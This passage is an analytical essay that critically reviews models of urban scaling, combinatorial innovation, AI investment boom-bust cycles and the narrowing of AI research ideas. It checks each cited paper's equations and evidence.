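*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) tested that assumption with yearly wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities was stable over the whole period and was 1.13 in 2006, but the exponent within individual cities varied widely and averaged about 4 to 5. For built-up area, the exponent across 19 cities was between 0.5 and 0.7, which would suggest that cities become denser as they grow, yet each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population. The paper concludes that the exponent across cities is a statistical pattern and generally does not describe how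 any one city grows.

The figure of 4 to 5 shouldn't replace 1.2 in the equation, though, because wages rise over time for reasons unrelated to a city's size. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while wages everywhere rise by 4%, its exponent will be about 5 even if size has no effect on pay. Marquis and Barthelemy cite later work by Bettencourt that makes a similar point about strong trends over time.

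Removing such trends brings the two exponents closer. In *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (2019), Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues tracked economic output and the length of water networks in 5,507 Brazilian municipalities. Each municipality had its own exponent, but after they removed outside influences and excluded places that barely grew, the average was close to the exponent across cities. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019), however, used data for 2000 to 2016 and found that the path of an individual city usually departs from the pattern across cities.

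Longer records would help, but West told the podcast The Great Simplification that nearly all the available city data are modern. For now, there is good evidence that large cities produce more per person, but a city's own growth follows an exponent of 1.1 or 1.2 at best on average. The length of the innovation cycles depends on that exponent.

### Kurzweil's succession without a fall

Ray Kurzweil, whose succession of S-curves appeared in the first section, also expects breakthroughs to come ever faster, but his model contains no collapse. He calls each basic approach to a problem a paradigm and the overall pattern the "law of accelerating returns". His standard example is computing, where shrinking the transistors on a chip is one paradigm in a longer series.

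In Sandberg's account of Kurzweil's model, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which produces exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, so the growth rate rises exponentially too. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow independently of knowledge, when growing knowledge would presumably make society richer. If they responded to knowledge at all, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

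Both theories describe accelerating waves of technological change, and Bettencourt and his co-authors cite Kurzweil's 2005 book as evidence of the acceleration. The theories differ over what happens when a breakthrough is late, because Bettencourt's model includes an upkeep term. Residents need food and housing every year, so a city whose output no longer covers upkeep shrinks until the next breakthrough. Kurzweil's theory concerns knowledge and the amount of computation a dollar buys. Neither falls just because engineers have run out of ways to improve it, so if the next paradigm comes ten years late, his curve stays flat for those ten years.

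Kurzweil's picture therefore suits the ability of the best AI systems, while the city equation suits the computing power in use, which needs continual upkeep.

Kurzweil's theory also has a gap, because he assumes that a successor will be ready when a paradigm runs out, much as Bettencourt and his co-authors put innovations into their model by assumption. His main evidence is a historical plot from which he concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Carroll doubts such counts because it is unclear what qualifies as an innovation, and asks whether each new iPhone model does.

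### Where the breakthroughs come from

Neither theory explains the supply of innovations. Models of combinatorial innovation do, by treating each new thing as a combination of existing ones. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, use the TAP equation, named after the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "theory of the adjacent possible":

next M = (1 − Σ) × M + A₁ × C(M, 1) + A₂ × C(M, 2) + … + A_M × C(M, M)

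M is the number of existing elements, such as tools or ideas. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and A_i is the chance that such a combination yields something new. Σ is the share of elements lost in each step. If nothing is lost and every A_i has the same value A, the equation simplifies to

next M = M + A × (2^M − 1)

With A at 0.01 and M starting at 5, the next values of M are 5.3, 5.7, 6.2, 6.9, 8.1, 11, 31 and about 21 million. If M changes continuously instead of in steps, it becomes infinite after the time taken by about 4.6 steps.

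Bellina and colleagues stress this difference because real systems are finite and change in discrete steps. They argue that the singularity is a product of the continuous approximation, and that its date has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow, because the equations contain no outside limits. The same applies to the city model. With the constants from the earlier example and steps of one time unit, the city equation raises N to the power 1.2 at each step.

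| Time | Size, continuous growth | Size, growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 112 | 64 |
| 2 | 944 | 147 |
| 3 | about 180,000 | 399 |
| 4 | none (infinite at 3.5) | 1,321 |

This objection weakens the city model's schedule for innovation, which depends on the time left before the singularity. Without a singularity, the next innovation is due when some resource runs out, and predicting that date requires information about the resource. People move to a city every day, so the continuous version is the better approximation there. AI developers train models in generations, which is closer to growth in steps, so the objection matters more for AI. Growth in steps is still explosive, though not infinite, as the jump from 31 to 21 million shows.

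The TAP equation can also produce a decline if elements can be lost, which Bellina and his co-authors assume does not happen. If a tenth of all elements are forgotten in each step and A is still 0.01, a system with 5 elements shrinks because it loses 0.5 and gains 0.31, while a system with 6 grows because it loses 0.6 and gains 0.63. The city model has the same kind of threshold, but there the decline comes from upkeep instead of forgetting.

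Old inventions can also lose their value for new work without disappearing. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that the effect depends on how inventions age. A singularity remains possible if usefulness fades gradually, so that even very old inventions still contribute a little, and if each new invention combines enough earlier ones. But if inventions drop out of use after a certain number of newer ones have appeared, the number of usable inventions stops growing. Early explosive growth then slows to a constant number of inventions per year, though the total never falls.

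Data on American patents do not settle which description is right. Solé and colleagues fitted a curve with a singularity to the totals since 1980, though they warned that the choice of period matters. Bellina and colleagues, using data up to 2020, describe the growth as exponential, which is slower than unrestricted combination would produce.

### Could AI research keep up?

The city model requires only a modest increase in the rate of major innovations. With b at 1.2, a city 32 times as large needs them twice as often. With a patent exponent of 1.27, it also produces about 80 times as many patents. If a constant share of patents led to major innovations, the ratio of supply to demand would rise about 40-fold. That share may well fall as the easier discoveries run out, but it would have to fall by a factor of about 40 before supply grew more slowly than demand.

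Delay is a more serious constraint. A breakthrough takes time to develop and spread, and more researchers can shorten that time only so far. Several breakthroughs can be in progress at once, so a long development time need not reduce their frequency unless each one depends on the one before. In the worked example, if every breakthrough takes one time unit and has to wait for the previous one, a city larger than about 5,100 can no longer produce them as often as its growth requires.

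AI that does research would shorten part of this delay, which is plausible because AI systems are already improving rapidly at the tasks that matter for AI research and development. But the same AI would probably also speed up growth, so breakthroughs would be needed more often. As an invented example, suppose that growth requires a breakthrough every ten years, and that each takes three years of research and one year of building factories or power stations. If AI makes both research and growth ten times as fast, a breakthrough is needed every year, but each takes 1.3 years because building still takes a year. That is too slow if work on each breakthrough can't start until the previous one is finished. A system can therefore fall behind even when research becomes ten times as fast, if another step stays slow.

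AI may also shorten the intervals directly. In the estimate for cities, the length of a cycle is proportional to the time a person takes to become productive, which is roughly 20 years, whereas a data centre takes much less time to build.

All of this assumes that b is above 1 for AI, meaning that doubling the computing power in use more than doubles the resources available for upkeep and expansion. The city data can't establish that. In 2007, Bettencourt and his co-authors thought their conclusions very likely applied to companies too. But West (2017) reported in *The Universal Laws of Growth and Pace* that companies differ from cities in this respect. Their innovation slows as they grow, their profits don't keep pace with their size, and they eventually die.

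Companies build most advanced AI, so the exponent could plausibly be below 1, at least for individual developers. In that case the equation gives growth towards a carrying capacity, with no singularity and no accelerating deadlines. The industry as a whole might still behave more like a city, since ideas and staff move between firms and new firms replace those that fail. Even then, the city equation would miss something important, because it limits spending to what a city produces, and AI developers can spend borrowed money for years before their revenue covers their costs.

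## Can investment and innovation alone cause repeated AI busts?

In the city model, a city can spend only what it produces, and innovation postpones its collapse. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) gives investment its own equation, and in its model innovation can bring a collapse closer. This appears to be the most direct formal model of AI booms and busts so far. In it, demand for a product collapses, and investment and supply then fall. The market equations do not include the ability of AI systems as a variable.

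Roman and Bertolotti first model technologies that help one another grow, then model the market for a single product, and finally combine the two.

### Technologies that raise one another's ceilings

Each technology follows the S-curve from the first section, except that its ceiling can rise:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × (total lead of the neighbouring technologies), or 0 if that total is negative

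Here y is the level of one technology, which can stand for its performance, its output or the demand for it. Its growth rate is r, and its carrying capacity is u. Neighbours are closely related technologies, and σ is the diffusion rate, which sets how fast their progress raises u. If a technology at level 10 has neighbours at 15 and 8, their total lead is 5 − 2 = 3, so its capacity grows by 3σ per unit of time. Capacity never shrinks. (The printed formula lacks a pair of brackets, but only this reading gives the plateaus that the paper reports.)

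Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten technologies with about five neighbours each. When growth was fast and diffusion slow, the whole group levelled off sooner and lower than when growth was slow and diffusion fast. Speeding up just one of the ten also noticeably reduced overall development.

This follows from the rule for capacity. A technology gains capacity only while its neighbours are ahead, and fast growth closes the gaps quickly. Suppose two technologies start at levels 10 and 1, each with a capacity of 100, and σ is 0.001. If both grow at a rate of 0.1, the one behind gains about 2.2 units of capacity before it catches up. If both grow half as fast, it gains about 4.4, because it spends about twice as long behind.

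Roman and Bertolotti liken fast growth with little diffusion to private AI development, and slow growth with plenty of diffusion to universities. The comparison depends on the rule that a technology must be more advanced than its neighbours to help them. If two equally advanced technologies could help each other, as chips and software plausibly do, they would lose much less by catching up quickly.

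As evidence, the paper cites computer processors, whose clock speeds stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. The evidence on language models is weaker. It is a projection of how much text developers will use for training and how much exists, so it shows that a resource may run out but doesn't show a trend in ability. In any case, this part of the model produces stacked S-curves, which never fall.

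### Supply, demand and investment for one product

The market model has three quantities: supply x, unmet demand y and investment z.

dx/dt = b × z − d × x

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u) − α × x × y

dz/dt = α × x × y − c × z

Investment creates supply at a rate b, and supply wears out at a rate d. Demand grows back towards the market's capacity u, and the paper compares this to hunger returning after a meal. The term α × x × y represents sales, which require both supply and demand. Sales reduce unmet demand and attract new investment, while old investment fades at a rate c.

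The paper starts with separate constants for how fast sales satisfy demand and how strongly they attract investment, then sets both equal to α. This simplification is harmless here because the point at which the market becomes unstable depends only on how strongly sales attract investment. For the same reason, "investment rate" is a fair name for α.

The paper's baseline values are b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, r = 0.01 and u = 100. With these values, the equations give the following resting levels, where a market would stay if it started there.

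| Investment rate α | Unmet demand | Supply | Investment | What the market does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Supply dies out |
| 0.002 | 50 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Settles |
| 0.004 | 25 | 1.9 | 3.8 | Settles |
| 0.006 | 17 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Keeps cycling |

Above a rate of 0.002, stronger investment leads to less supply in the long run, because sellers keep unmet demand so low that it regrows slowly. Above a critical rate, the market no longer settles at all. In slightly tidied form, Roman and Bertolotti's formula for that rate is

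critical α = [s + √(s² + 4cdr × (c + d))] / (2 × b × u), where s = c² + 3cd + d²

With the baseline values, the critical rate is 0.0254/5 = 0.00508, which the paper rounds to 0.005.

Above the critical rate, the market enters a limit cycle. Strong demand raises sales, which leads to more investment and, after a lag, more supply. By the time supply peaks, it has used up most of the demand. Sales and investment then drop, supply slowly wears out, and demand grows back. Just above the critical rate, these swings are too mild to be crashes, but they widen as α rises.

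The threshold is easier to grasp with a number that epidemiologists use for infections. Suppose that a single unit of supply enters a market that nobody yet serves. Over its lifetime it attracts investment, which creates further supply. The number of new units that result is

α × b × u / (c × d)

If this reproduction number is below 1, supply dies out. With the baseline values, the market settles if the number is between 1 and 5.08 and cycles if it is higher. The formula for the critical rate implies that the threshold for cycles is above 5 whatever the constants are. This threshold is lowest when investment fades about as fast as supply wears out, which the paper assumes. If investment faded ten times as fast, the threshold would be at least 13. The paper's baseline is therefore close to the least stable case that the equations allow.

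### How growing capacity makes the market unstable

The full model gives each of the ten technologies its own supply, demand and investment. A technology's capacity rises while demand for its neighbours is, on balance, ahead of demand for it.

Roman and Bertolotti found that demand overshoots, falls back and settles when the investment and diffusion rates are both 0.001. When they raised the diffusion rate to 0.005 and kept the investment rate the same, demand went through irregular booms and busts, which generally grew larger over time.

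In both runs, the investment rate was only a fifth of the critical rate for a single product with a capacity of 100. Growing capacity may explain why the market could still become unstable. In the formula, the critical rate varies inversely with capacity, so at an investment rate of 0.001, a single product becomes unstable once its capacity reaches about 508. At a capacity of 200 it would settle with a supply of 5, and at 400 with a supply of 7.5. Unmet demand would settle at 100 in both cases, which is a smaller share of the larger capacity. This explanation assumes that capacity changes slowly compared with the market, so the exact threshold on the network will differ.

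Progress in related technologies therefore destabilizes the market by enlarging it. Since capacity never shrinks, a market that has become unstable cannot stabilize unless investment weakens. The swings also reinforce themselves, because once products boom at different times, some are always ahead of others, and each gap adds more capacity. Roman and Bertolotti's short abstract, *Diffusion of technological innovation on networks leads to chaotic boom-bust cycles*, describes cycles that begin in step across the network and later become irregular.

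The shape of the network also affects stability. Roman and Bertolotti compared networks in which every technology has a similar number of neighbours with networks in which a few hubs have very many. The hub-dominated networks became unstable at lower rates of investment and diffusion. They attribute this to hubs synchronizing and amplifying local booms. The capacity rule may also contribute, because it adds up the leads of all neighbours. A hub with nine neighbours that are each 10 units ahead gains capacity nine times as fast as a technology with one such neighbour.

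To test for chaos, they ran the model twice with starting levels of demand that differed by 0.01, using an investment rate of 0.001 and a diffusion rate of 0.005. The gap between the runs grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time, which is the usual sign of chaos. At that rate, the gap would take about 4,600 time units to grow a hundredfold. Near the single-product threshold, a full cycle takes about 450 time units, so a small error in measuring demand might not spoil a forecast for several cycles.

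The test covers only one combination of settings, and if swings keep growing, that growth can cause part of the gap between two runs. The paper's map of stable and unstable settings records only how far average demand drops from its peak, which does not distinguish chaos from a large regular cycle. The evidence for large busts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are chaotic.

### The last bust

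In the simulations, demand booms and busts irregularly for a time, then falls to zero and doesn't recover. Roman and Bertolotti call this pattern transient chaos. The delayed-capacity equation in the second section behaves similarly, with ever higher peaks followed by extinction.

The final zero is puzzling because the equations as written do not allow it. Every term in the demand equation is proportional to demand, so demand can shrink towards zero but never reach it. When sales stop, supply wears out and the remaining demand starts to grow again. Recovery could be very slow. Demand that had dropped to a billionth of a unit would need about 2,100 time units to grow back to one unit, even with no supply to hold it down.

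The zero may therefore come from how a computer solves the equations in small steps. In *Global history, the emergence of chaos and inducing sustainability in networks*, Roman and Bertolotti (2023) had used a very similar model for societies that exhaust their natural resources, with resources in place of demand. They added a term, which the AI model lacks, to keep the calculation stable near zero, and warned that the network would be more prone to numerical errors without it.

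The distinction may not matter much for a real market, because a product with a billionth of a customer effectively has none, and somebody would have to relaunch it. But the zero comes from particular simulations and does not prove that an AI market must eventually disappear.

### The comparison with NFTs

Roman and Bertolotti's main evidence for the full model comes from non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership for things like images and game items. They used a record of 6.1 million trades from 2017 to 2021, which Nadini, Alessandretti and colleagues had assembled in *Mapping the NFT revolution* (2021). Roman and Bertolotti judged that the sharp, irregular swings in trading resemble their simulation, and concluded that investment or diffusion must be high in the NFT market.

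They made this comparison by eye. They chose parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and say that these are not faithfully calibrated to any real system. Many models can produce irregular spikes, so a visual resemblance is only weak evidence for this one.

The paper's stand-in for demand, the number of trades, is also a poor match for y, which represents unmet demand in the equations. Completed trades correspond to the sales term, α × x × y, which can be high while y is falling.

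Another weakness is that the graph stops before most of the boom. In the journal version, *Toward a new AI winter* (2025), the plotted trades run from July 2018 to November 2020. According to Nadini and colleagues, total trading stayed at roughly $60,000 a day until mid-2020 and was 150 times larger by March 2021.

Later events offer a better test, with mixed results. Monthly NFT trading fell by 97% between January and September 2022 (Carpenter, 2022, *The NFT market is in shambles. Here's what could come next*). This huge boom and bust fits the model's tendency towards larger swings, but one episode doesn't show that the pattern repeats. More recently, the news site Digital Today reported that trading volume fell by 37% in 2025 while the number of newly issued NFTs rose by 25%. In the model, weak sales reduce investment and eventually supply. That does not seem to have happened with NFTs,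 perhaps because they cost so little to create.

### Do the equations suit AI?

The supply equation suits AI fairly well. Sales do not use up supply in the equation, so x behaves like productive capacity, such as a data centre that remains after serving requests. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, notes that customers cannot store or resell the tokens they buy, which are the fragments of text that developers charge for. Customers therefore cannot hoard these tokens in the hope of a higher price, so AI lacks one cause of the swings in the NFT market. People can still speculate on the shares of AI companies, but the model contains neither shares nor prices.

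Demand for AI is harder to fit to the equation, which assumes that a purchase satisfies a need that then returns at its own pace. Using AI may lead people to use it more. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It found some evidence that very cheap models led people to use them for far more tasks and to consume more in total, although overall demand responds only weakly to price.

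*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. Its statistical tests could not establish whether lower prices caused the increase. Developers may instead have given harder work to better models.

If use creates more use, an AI version of the model would need capacity to rise with a product's own sales. That would not necessarily make busts less likely, because in these equations a larger capacity moves the system closer to instability.

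The combined model's link between technologies is also questionable. In it, a technology raises its neighbours' capacity through unmet demand for that technology, so plentiful supply weakens the effect. But Roman and Bertolotti's own example of one technology helping others is the transistor, which spread through industry because people could buy it. A version in which available supply raises the neighbours' capacity would fit that example better and might have different thresholds.

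Investment is the part of the model that fits AI least well. In the model, investors respond to present sales, but money is flowing into AI mostly because people expect profits later. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), an institution owned by central banks, found that AI firms are shifting from their own cash flow to debt, and that the boom depends on their meeting high earnings expectations. It considered the risks to financial stability moderate.

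Investors' expectations could make the cycle milder or worse. Investors who saw a glut coming might hold back early, which nobody in the model can do. But they might also all withdraw at once, whereas investment in the model falls by only 5% per unit of time when sales stop.

The baseline constants don't describe AI either. If supply means hardware that lasts five years on average, then one time unit is three months and a cycle near the threshold takes about 110 years. For a more plausible example, suppose hardware lasts five years, investment fades over about one year, and unmet demand in a nearly empty market would grow 2.7-fold each year. The threshold for the reproduction number is then about 8.9, and a cycle near the threshold takes about 17 years.

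With those invented constants, supply that doubled every year in an unserved market would imply a reproduction number of about 7.6, slightly below the threshold. Supply that tripled every year would imply about 13.6, well above it. Rapid growth could therefore put an AI market in the unstable range, but this calculation assumes that sales attract all the investment. When borrowed money pays for the growth, the growth rate no longer shows how strongly investment responds to sales, and stability in the model depends on that response.

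### Other models of an AI bust

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Roman and Bertolotti yet, but economists have built other models of an AI bust. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each firm spends heavily to outdo the others, so together they invest about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, and around three times that level where demand responds less to price. This overspending leaves them vulnerable if revenue is lower than expected, and the bust is deeper after a larger boom.

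This model is based more closely on AI than Roman and Bertolotti's, because the working paper calibrates it with company accounts and disclosed deals. In both models, heavy investment makes a bust worse and concentration makes a network more fragile. In the working paper, though, the links between firms are financial, and trouble spreads through debts and shareholdings. Fortune (2026) describes similar modelling by the bank's economists, in which competition drives up spending until the sector's total surplus shrinks and could turn negative. They warned of a "protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint.

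The bust in the contest models depends on how productive AI turns out to be. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, supply can overshoot demand and cause a bust even if the product works as well as buyers hoped. This claim is stronger but has less evidence behind it. The contest models also describe the end of one boom, not a series of busts with recoveries between them.

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) shows how a bust could leave a lasting gain. In the model, investors temporarily overestimate the return on AI, so share prices rise and companies build more than they otherwise would. As AI takes over tasks, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it, and their saving eventually makes a large stock of capital cheaper to maintain. If companies have built enough before investors learn the actual return, share prices fall but the capital remains, and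 workers earn higher wages, though a smaller share of total income. If investors learn it too soon, the economy returns to its earlier path with little AI.

In Caballero's model, investors thus cause valuations to fall without a matching fall in computing power. This cannot happen in Roman and Bertolotti's model, because supply shrinks whenever new investment fails to replace what wears out, and investment requires sales. The two models differ mainly over whether a large stock of AI capital can sustain itself after investors lose their enthusiasm.

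### Would the proposed remedies work?

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment, open standards and knowledge sharing, and public funding that supports basic research during downturns.

The proposal to slow investment follows most directly from their equations. With a capacity of 100, cutting the investment rate from 0.006 to 0.002 ends the cycle and raises the resting level of supply from 1.4 to 2.5. If capacity keeps growing, the investment rate has to keep falling in proportion, to 0.001 at a capacity of about 500 and to 0.0001 at about 5,000. *The AI investment race* supports the proposal for a different reason, since it finds too much investment even before any bust. In Caballero's model, however, a slowdown at the wrong moment could end the build-up before it can sustain itself. The case for slower investment is reasonable, but it depends on which of these models is closer to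 the truth.

The proposal for open standards conflicts with one of the paper's results. In the model without a market, more diffusion gives longer growth and a higher plateau. In the combined model, the only one that produces busts on a network, more diffusion turns a stable market into an unstable one. Roman and Bertolotti partly answer this by arguing that open standards can spread connections more evenly and so reduce the influence of hubs, which raises the threshold for instability. But open standards would probably also speed up diffusion, which pushes the market towards instability. Roman and Bertolotti did not calculate which effect is larger.

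Their 2023 model adds to the doubt. In it, people migrate between societies, and this diffusion can stabilize a network that contains unsustainable members. Migration evens out the pressure by moving people from one society to another. In the AI model, diffusion raises the capacity of technologies that are behind and takes nothing from those ahead. Whether diffusion helps therefore depends on what spreads, and shared standards could plausibly act in either way.

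The equations contain neither a government nor a stock of basic research, so they do not directly represent public funding in downturns. A rough substitute is a constant public contribution g to investment. With the baseline constants, supply would then never settle below 10 × g, so some producers would survive each bust. This would protect supply but not demand, and it could even slow the return of demand by leaving more supply in a depressed market. The better argument for such funding, which does not depend on the model, is that it keeps researchers at work when private investors withdraw.

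## Do breakthroughs in AI exhaust the ideas that the next one needs?

In Roman and Bertolotti's model, progress in one technology can only raise the ceilings of its neighbours. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that a breakthrough can also hinder the next one. It draws so many researchers to the winning method that the number of ideas they actively pursue falls, leaving too few alternatives for the next breakthrough to build on.

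They study three breakthroughs: AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012; the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models; and large language models themselves. Their main data are the titles and abstracts of 7.2 million computer-science papers, published from 1990 to 2025, from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They also track 3.7 million authors and analyse 73,089 peer reviews.

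### How to count ideas

Lu and colleagues treat each noun as a possible idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is born when it first becomes stable, dies after three years in a row without being stable, and returns if it becomes stable again. The table follows an invented noun.

| Year | Papers using the noun | Stable? | Status |
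|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 12 | Yes | Born |
| 2012 | 15 | Yes | Active |
| 2013 | 11 | No | Active |
| 2014 | 6 | No | Active |
| 2015 | 5 | No | Dead |
| 2016 | 3 | No | Dead |
| 2017 | 14 (then 20 in 2018) | Yes | Returns |

"Dead" therefore means little used, since five papers still used this noun in the year it died. The stock of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones. Under these rules, it equals the number that were stable in at least one of the past three years.

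Lu and colleagues then fit a separate curve to the stock in each of three periods: before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Up to a year t_d, the curve is an S-curve:

L(t) = n₀ + K/(1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

After t_d, the stock is L(t) × e^(−d × (t − t_d)). Here n₀ is the level inherited from the previous period, n₀ + K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, t₀ is the midpoint, and d is the rate of decline. If d is 0.03, the stock is 3% below the S-curve one year after t_d and 14% below it after five. The stock can still be growing while it is below the S-curve, if the curve is rising fast enough.

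### What they found

New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then tailed off both times. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the stock of active ideas, but the stock later fell below it. Lu and colleagues call this drop modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, but give no percentages. They also see the stock bending downwards since 2022, before reaching a new ceiling, though they consider that period "too thin for a definitive claim".

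Attention in computer science also narrowed. This was measured by taking the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed around 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. It can rise just because a field grows, since in a tiny sample every keyword might appear only once, which would make the coefficient 0. But computer science also grew a great deal before 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

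Lu and colleagues also labelled each author, year by year, as working in AI, systems or theory. They found 918,862 changes of label, 53.8% of them into AI. The other 46.2% include all departures from AI, so AI had a net gain of at least about 70,000 moves. However, these moves span all 36 years, and a single paper can be enough to change a label. They describe the typical migrant as mid-career, but the probability of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, which is late in most careers.

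Peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues report the fall at both AI and non-AI venues, and suggest that conferences are struggling to match papers with experts. The comparison over time is weak because ICLR, a deep-learning conference, is the only venue they list before 2021, and most of the 45 venues appear only from 2023. Part of the fall could therefore come from the change of venues.

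### Lost variety or harder ideas?

Economists already explained slowing progress with "fishing-out" models, in which researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity was halving about every 13 years before language models gave it a recent boost. In fishing-out models, the research community affects progress only through its size, and the stock of known ideas may grow slowly but never shrinks.

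Lu and colleagues think the difficulty also depends on how researchers divide their attention. New methods combine older ones, so the number of approaches people keep working on matters. Suppose a field has 100 approaches and any two might combine into something new, which gives 4,950 pairs. If everyone works on the same 20, only 190 pairs remain, and hiring ten times as many people to work on those 20 adds no pairs.

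The two explanations call for different remedies. If easy ideas are running out, ever more effort can keep progress going. Spreading attention across more methods helps if variety is running out, whereas more effort on the winning method doesn't.

Lu and colleagues compare the loss of variety to the history of Tasmania, where people lost bone tools and fishing over several thousand years after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. In formal models, such losses occur because the pool of people to learn from shrinks. The pool in AI is enormous, but its members increasingly learn the same things.

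The comparison is weakest on written records, because an abandoned AI method remains in the published literature. Neural networks were a minority pursuit for decades before AlexNet. When a method goes out of fashion, fewer people know how to use it, but that loss is reversible.

Breakthroughs may also help newcomers. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers and found that those who had succeeded before AlexNet were slower to adapt to deep learning. Researchers who stuck with old topics tended to publish more papers but have less impact, which gave lower-status researchers an opportunity. The shift that concentrates attention can therefore also weaken the people best placed to defend the previous consensus.

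### A simulation of peer review

Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues argue that this rule could narrow the field further. The rule is recent and began at about the same time as the boom in language models, so they couldn't isolate its effect in real data and built a simulation instead.

The model places 100 scientists on a two-dimensional map of topics. Five prolific scientists start close together and submit about 20 papers each per round, while the other 95 are more scattered and submit about two each. Three reviewers score each paper, the top quarter are accepted, and scientists drift towards the topics of their own papers, especially accepted ones. The more closely the amount scientists review depends on how much they submit, the more tightly accepted papers cluster around the tastes of the prolific five.

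The settings make this result almost inevitable. Without the rule, the prolific five supply 5% of the reviewing capacity, but under a moderate version they supply about 31%, before any matching by topic. Reviewers mark papers down when they are far from the reviewer's own taste or from the author's expertise. Authors in the model hardly ever stray from their expertise, so scores depend almost entirely on the reviewer's taste. Reviewers who could recognise good work outside their own taste would weaken the effect. Lu and colleagues present the model as an "illustrative existence proof" and say it is not a prediction. It shows that such a rule could narrow a field, but not that it has done so.

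### Did the stock of ideas really fall?

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Chain of thought", the technique of having a language model write out its reasoning, was a new idea named with old nouns. A noun can also disappear because authors have settled on a different word for the same thing. Lu and colleagues answer this objection well by repeating the analysis with noun phrases and finding the same pattern.

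The count also depends on how many abstracts OpenAlex holds, a problem that using phrases doesn't solve. The threshold is ten papers however large the field is, so extra abstracts add stable nouns and missing ones remove them. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the catalogue, reports that 40% of its records have no abstract. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) reports that OpenAlex removed abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in 2022 and appeared to be doing the same for Elsevier in 2024, which could affect up to 11.5 million articles.

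The quality of the remaining abstracts has also changed. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, found faults in about 20% of sampled abstracts from before 2000 but about 6% of those since 2020. Some contained website menus or cookie notices, which add nouns that don't belong to the abstract.

The removals affected both old and new papers, so these problems could bias the result in either direction. Lu and colleagues varied how they extracted ideas but not which papers they included. Repeating the count with the same number of valid abstracts from each year would be a useful test.

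The bias in the latest years is easier to predict. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers used it in 2025, and a catalogue downloaded in December 2025 lacks papers added later. No noun can count as stable in 2025 without data for 2026, so if the series runs to 2025, the active stock must fall or stay level in the final year, whatever researchers are doing. The downward bend since 2022 is therefore very weak evidence. This problem doesn't affect the drop after AlexNet, but it may affect the steeper drop after the Transformer, because the curve for that period covers all years after 2017.

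The fitted curves add little support. Each has six constants, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly data points, so a close fit there is unsurprising. The formula also assumes a decline at the end of each period, so the fits don't test for one.

There are also too few breakthroughs to show that stronger ones exhaust ideas faster. Each was stronger than the one before, so anything else that changed over time, such as the size of conferences, could explain the pattern equally well.

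Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. New nouns peaked as cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method, matured in the 2010s, and peaked again, at a lower level, after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. This is the best evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to computer science, although the data come from the same catalogue.

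Structural biology is also Lu and colleagues' clearest example of a recovery. Active ideas had begun to decline after cryo-electron microscopy but grew again after AlphaFold, much more strongly than new ideas did. They think AlphaFold revived questions that researchers had almost abandoned. If so, a breakthrough can replenish the stock of ideas as well as deplete it.

The measured stock of ideas also leaves out unpublished company research, so it shrinks if companies stop publishing, even if their researchers are pursuing as many ideas as before. However, *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that published research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and focused on deep learning methods that need a lot of data, so the missing work might not add much variety. Secrecy could also cause the shortage that Lu and colleagues fear, because outsiders can't build on ideas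 they haven't heard of.

### Narrow research and rapid progress

AI systems improved quickly while researchers' attention was narrowing, and METR's evaluations in late 2026 still showed rapid gains. Concentration may have helped, since thousands of people refining one method can soon find its best uses. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they question whether enough variety remains to produce a successor once the current method stops improving.

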